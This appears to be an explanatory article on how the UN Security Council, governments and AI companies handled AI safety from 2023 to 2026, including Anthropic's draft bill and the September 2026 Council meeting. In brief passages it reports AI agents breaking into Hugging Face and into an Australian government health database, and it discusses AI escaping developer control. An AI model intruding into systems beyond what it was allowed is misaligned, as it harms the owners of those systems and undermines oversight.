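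That threshold is part of Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic had stated in the first week of November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

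Anthropic was therefore best placed to act on METR's findings. It wrote the threshold, had revised it since its previous risk report, and decided for itself when it applied. Congress could hear witnesses, and METR's president had testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents in September, as recorded in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Congress could also demand the documents, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed a call for it to subpoena Anthropic. But METR's findings did not oblige any American official to make a decision. METR can only publish, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

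### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would give the government a legal power missing from Clark's speech, the power to block a model, but only in narrow circumstances. The model would have to imminently risk killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

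Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would do the testing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the terms as *Politico* described them. The AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it.

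This differs considerably from what Clark told the Council. He had asked governments to develop their own capacity, and in 2021 he and Whittlestone had accepted outside contractors only if governments set the objectives and kept a large degree of control. They had also listed company-funded measurement among the likely results of government inaction. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the result. Paid evaluators are not necessarily compliant, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and the 72-hour rule would at least bring the worst findings to the government.

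The draft would also have given the government no grounds to intervene based on METR's findings. Faster AI research is not among the dangers the draft lists, and METR had judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim went further in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), calling the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. He argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop, and that a weak federal law could prevent a stronger one. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. A single federal standard is simpler for a company that operates nationwide, but states would lose some of their power to pass stricter rules than Congress.

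Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and reflected proposals the company had been putting to federal and state lawmakers since June. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In the company's favour, the draft would make some test results grounds for government action, which the voluntary commitments of 2023 never did. But it sets a very high threshold for that action and largely lets companies choose and pay their own testers.

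## How states responded, and AI at the Security Council since

In his opening speech, Guterres raised some of the same problems as Clark. He said the private sector's leading role in AI had few parallels among strategic technologies, and that governments had a "huge skills gap". Clark wanted governments to close that gap by building their own expertise, and Guterres also wanted an international solution. He welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He did not choose between them, although nuclear inspectors have very different powers from a panel of scientists.

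Clark had compared AI to human labour, but Zeng called current systems information-processing tools that only seem intelligent, and argued that they should never replace humans. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a company can sell a system as a substitute for a worker whether or not the system understands anything. Zeng also warned that AI could cause human extinction, which Clark had not mentioned. Zeng thought experts would reach agreement more easily than diplomats and proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI, but no member took up the idea that morning.

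### What the members took from Clark

All 15 members then made statements. Many thanked Clark by name, but according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, only the Swiss ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, credited him with an idea. She wanted a common framework for everyone who develops or uses AI, and said Clark had made the need for one "very clear". She was giving him generous credit, because he had asked for shared development and better tests but had not described a framework. Diplomats usually arrive with a finished text, so the lack of similar credit from the others is weak evidence of what they thought of him.

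Several states shared Clark's worry about unpredictability. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that some models had abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and Albania's ambassador said that engineers often could not fully explain a model's outputs. States also shared his concern about misuse. Albania mentioned biological weapons, and Brazil was alarmed by reports that AI could help design new pathogens and poisons.

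China came closest to Clark on testing. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for evaluation throughout an AI system's life, so that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". Clark's speech had not included any such response to a bad test result. But Zhang also wanted each country to be free to design rules that suited its own conditions, and countries with separate rules need not accept one another's test results. He also objected to rich countries obstructing the technological progress of others, apparently meaning American limits on chip exports.

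Russia came closest to supporting Clark on corporate power. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, said that digital technologies were concentrating economic power in fewer hands, and that governments had "consistently lagged behind" companies and should now take the lead. But he drew a very different conclusion from Clark's about the uncertainty around AI. Because so much was unknown, he thought specialists should first study the risks, probably for years, and he doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss them. He opposed any supranational oversight body. His example of good practice was a Russian code of ethics that created no legal obligations, which is hard to reconcile with his call for governments to take the lead.

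Polyanskiy had also asked an AI system whether AI threatened peace. It answered that AI could pose certain threats and listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He told the Council that the system agreed with him that the connection was "somewhat artificial".

Brazil and Ghana also had doubts about the venue, in their case because they wanted more countries to have a say. Brazil's ambassador, who had ChatGPT write his opening paragraph, pointed out that AI was mostly a civilian technology. He warned against treating it mainly as a security problem and preferred the General Assembly. Ghana argued that every UN member had an equal stake in the rules, so the Council should not write them alone.

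The United States emphasised cooperation with companies. Its representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described NIST's voluntary guidelines and a White House meeting with AI companies that May. He was open to further Council discussions, including on when to act against misuse, but proposed no new powers over developers. The United Arab Emirates worried that rigid rules would hold back emerging economies, while Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework.

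The Council adopted nothing. No member mentioned regulatory capture, the companies' information advantage or Clark's comparison with labour. Most talked about autonomous weapons, which Clark had left out. This is probably because governments had been negotiating over such weapons for years and had positions ready, whereas few had a position on testing commercial chatbots.

### How the press reported it

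The Associated Press headline began "Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted". Clark, who did not use those words, said that governments could not leave AI's development solely to private companies and that good evaluations would let companies earn the world's trust. The headline is a fair inference, since a company that still has to earn trust does not fully have it, but it makes him sound like an opponent of the industry. The phrase "cannot be trusted" appears in the record in Zeng's remarks about AI systems.

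The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, apparently a Reuters report, emphasized Guterres and his support for a new UN body, while the Associated Press emphasized an executive's criticism of his own industry. The Express Tribune version introduced Clark as a co-founder of a "high-profile AI startup".

The UN's official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, covered Clark at more length. It quoted his main sentence about the private sector and reported his call for evaluation, but left out his points about the information advantage and regulatory capture. Its readers therefore learned what Clark feared and what he wanted, but not the reasoning that connected them.

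### Summits and new UN bodies

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Participants including the United States and China agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists two successor summits. The one in Seoul in May 2024 produced a similar declaration, and the one in Paris in February 2025 produced an agreed statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. This change mattered for Clark's proposal because the summits no longer centred on testing the most dangerous systems.

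None of this shows that Clark's speech had an effect. Britain had announced its summit nearly six weeks before he spoke, and Guterres announced an advisory board on AI earlier in the same Council meeting.

That board's final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. The General Assembly created both as permanent institutions in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets each of them express its views. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the bodies Guterres had named as a model. It assesses research but cannot inspect companies or require them to submit AI models for testing.

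The panel can still reduce the information advantage a little. In September 2026 it published an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave small countries a source on the incident other than the companies. The dialogue has a harder task because, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), governments and companies still do not agree about the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them.

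### The Council's four main meetings on AI

| Meeting | Presidency | Outside briefers | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) | AI's effects on peace and security |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi (both academic computer scientists) | Opportunities and risks, with a wider debate |
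| September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Safety risks of the most capable systems |

In December 2024, according to a United Nations transcript, Guterres reminded members that he had welcomed the idea of a new UN entity at the first meeting in July 2023. He also warned that faked video and audio could set off diplomatic crises, and that data centres' demand for energy, water and minerals was creating dangerous competition.

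The 2025 debate had a more dramatic tone. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired it and compared the task of managing AI to the UN's original task of managing nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. Britain's statement, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, described superintelligence as "on the horizon" and warned of new chemical and biological weapons within easy reach of hostile groups. Two years earlier, Britain had put much more emphasis on AI's benefits. Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, and warned about the concentration of technological power.

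At the end of that year, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI, which did not commit the other 11 members or the Council itself. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four urged countries to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks" and avoided forcing early decisions on disputed points.

AI became important to almost every government, which explains all these meetings more simply than Clark's influence does. In 2022, five delegations raised AI in their General Assembly speeches. In 2026, it came up in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

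### 23 September 2026

France called the 2026 meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including that people might lose control of it. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI was making expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more widely available.

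The news that day strengthened the French case. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics in June. Russia had maintained in 2023 that the link between AI and international security is artificial, a position that is hard to maintain when one country's AI system enters another government's computers.

Bengio spoke first and warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. His list is very close to Clark's from 2023, although loss of control is a more extreme danger than the unpredictability Clark named, since developers may still be able to switch off a system that surprises them. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Stanciuc reported that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI, which would let officials refuse permission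 to a developer.

Amodei, who runs the company Clark co-founded, gave a shorter list of main risks: misuse, with biological weapons as his example, and AI that advances beyond its developers' ability to control it. He did not include control by a few companies. His remark that the problem is "bigger than any one company" is a reason for companies and governments to cooperate, and does not imply that the companies have too much power. Altman warned more directly of a world in which "power is concentrated" and decisions are opaque.

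Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out Amodei's three proposals:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess the most capable AI and check whether others were keeping their commitments;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents.

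The second and third proposals continue Clark's, but Amodei added checks between governments. Clark had been concerned with whether a state could hold a company to account. Amodei also wanted rival states to be able to trust one another's promises, which is harder because a government may refuse to give foreigners access to an AI system that its own armed forces use.

The ban on AI-made biological weapons would change less than it seems, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits states from developing such weapons with any tool, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires them to outlaw such work by private groups. A new agreement would need to add duties for AI developers, such as testing whether their models can help someone make biological weapons and blocking that help. Anthropic already does both. The convention has no inspectors, which makes verification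 the more valuable of Amodei's ideas and the harder one to negotiate.

Amodei combined the warning with confidence in his company and its technology. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. He also described a new enzyme system that Claude had discovered, which might one day help with gene therapy. According to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026), Amodei called the finding preliminary and thought that AI might match "a country of geniuses" within two years.

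He and Altman promised to slow down if safety required it. Both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". That does not prove bad faith, because they had promised only to slow down, and only in case of danger. But governments could not easily tell whether these releases were safe, a problem Clark had wanted public testing to solve.

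Some observers were suspicious of the warnings. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. That would be close to the regulatory capture Clark had warned about, and his own company would be among those that benefited. Bengio acknowledged that many people saw the warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Their confirmation is a good reason to believe in the danger, but it does not settle whether the companies' preferred rules are the right ones.

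Delangue, whose company had been the victim of the July attack, disagreed with the other executives about secrecy. He wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents do, and he favoured open-source AI to spread power more widely. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) includes his best evidence, which is that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His company hosts open models, so he also had a commercial interest in this argument, but the example does show that safeguards against attackers can hinder defenders.

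### Three large powers, no common position

The American government rejected much of what the American executives had asked for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. In 2023 the American representative had been satisfied with voluntary guidelines but had not warned the UN to stay out, so the main difference is the hostility to international rules.

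China again supported a shared system. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for more solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) wrote that Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to set its own domestic controls and any international talks to proceed by consensus among governments. They also quoted Britain's foreign secretary, who wanted governments to ensure that AI companies were transparent. That was firmer than the British line in 2023, when Cleverly said companies would need to "work with us".

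A binding Council decision on AI oversight is unlikely because the United States and Russia can each veto a resolution, and neither wants an international body to supervise AI. Russia prefers a consensus rule, which would give every participant something like a veto.

Outside the Council, the United States and China reached a limited deal on AI incidents during the same week. Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation listed it among the main developments. The deal partly resembles the incident notifications that Amodei, Altman and Bengio all wanted, but because it involves only two governments, it does not entitle the rest of the world to any new information.

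The title of the same centre's September 2026 report, *Aware but Unwired*, describes the Council's difficulty. The Council had debated AI repeatedly, issued statements, heard warnings from executives and academics, and held an informal dialogue on 2 September. Its members were aware of the problem but lacked the arrangements to deal with it. In March 2026, Security Council Report had asked in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* whether the Council was "wired for purpose". The difficulty is partly political, since members had long disagreed about whether AI was the Council's business, and partly a shortage of expertise, which Guterres and Clark had both described in 2023. At the September meeting, three of the four people who explained frontier AI to the Council ran AI companies.

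Guterres returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in a Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, backed by independent oversight, and for AI companies to be accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines are. Clark had proposed much of this in 2023, with milder language about the companies, and it was still only a request. Guterres also asked governments to begin negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, though in July 2023 he had wanted those negotiations to finish by 2026.
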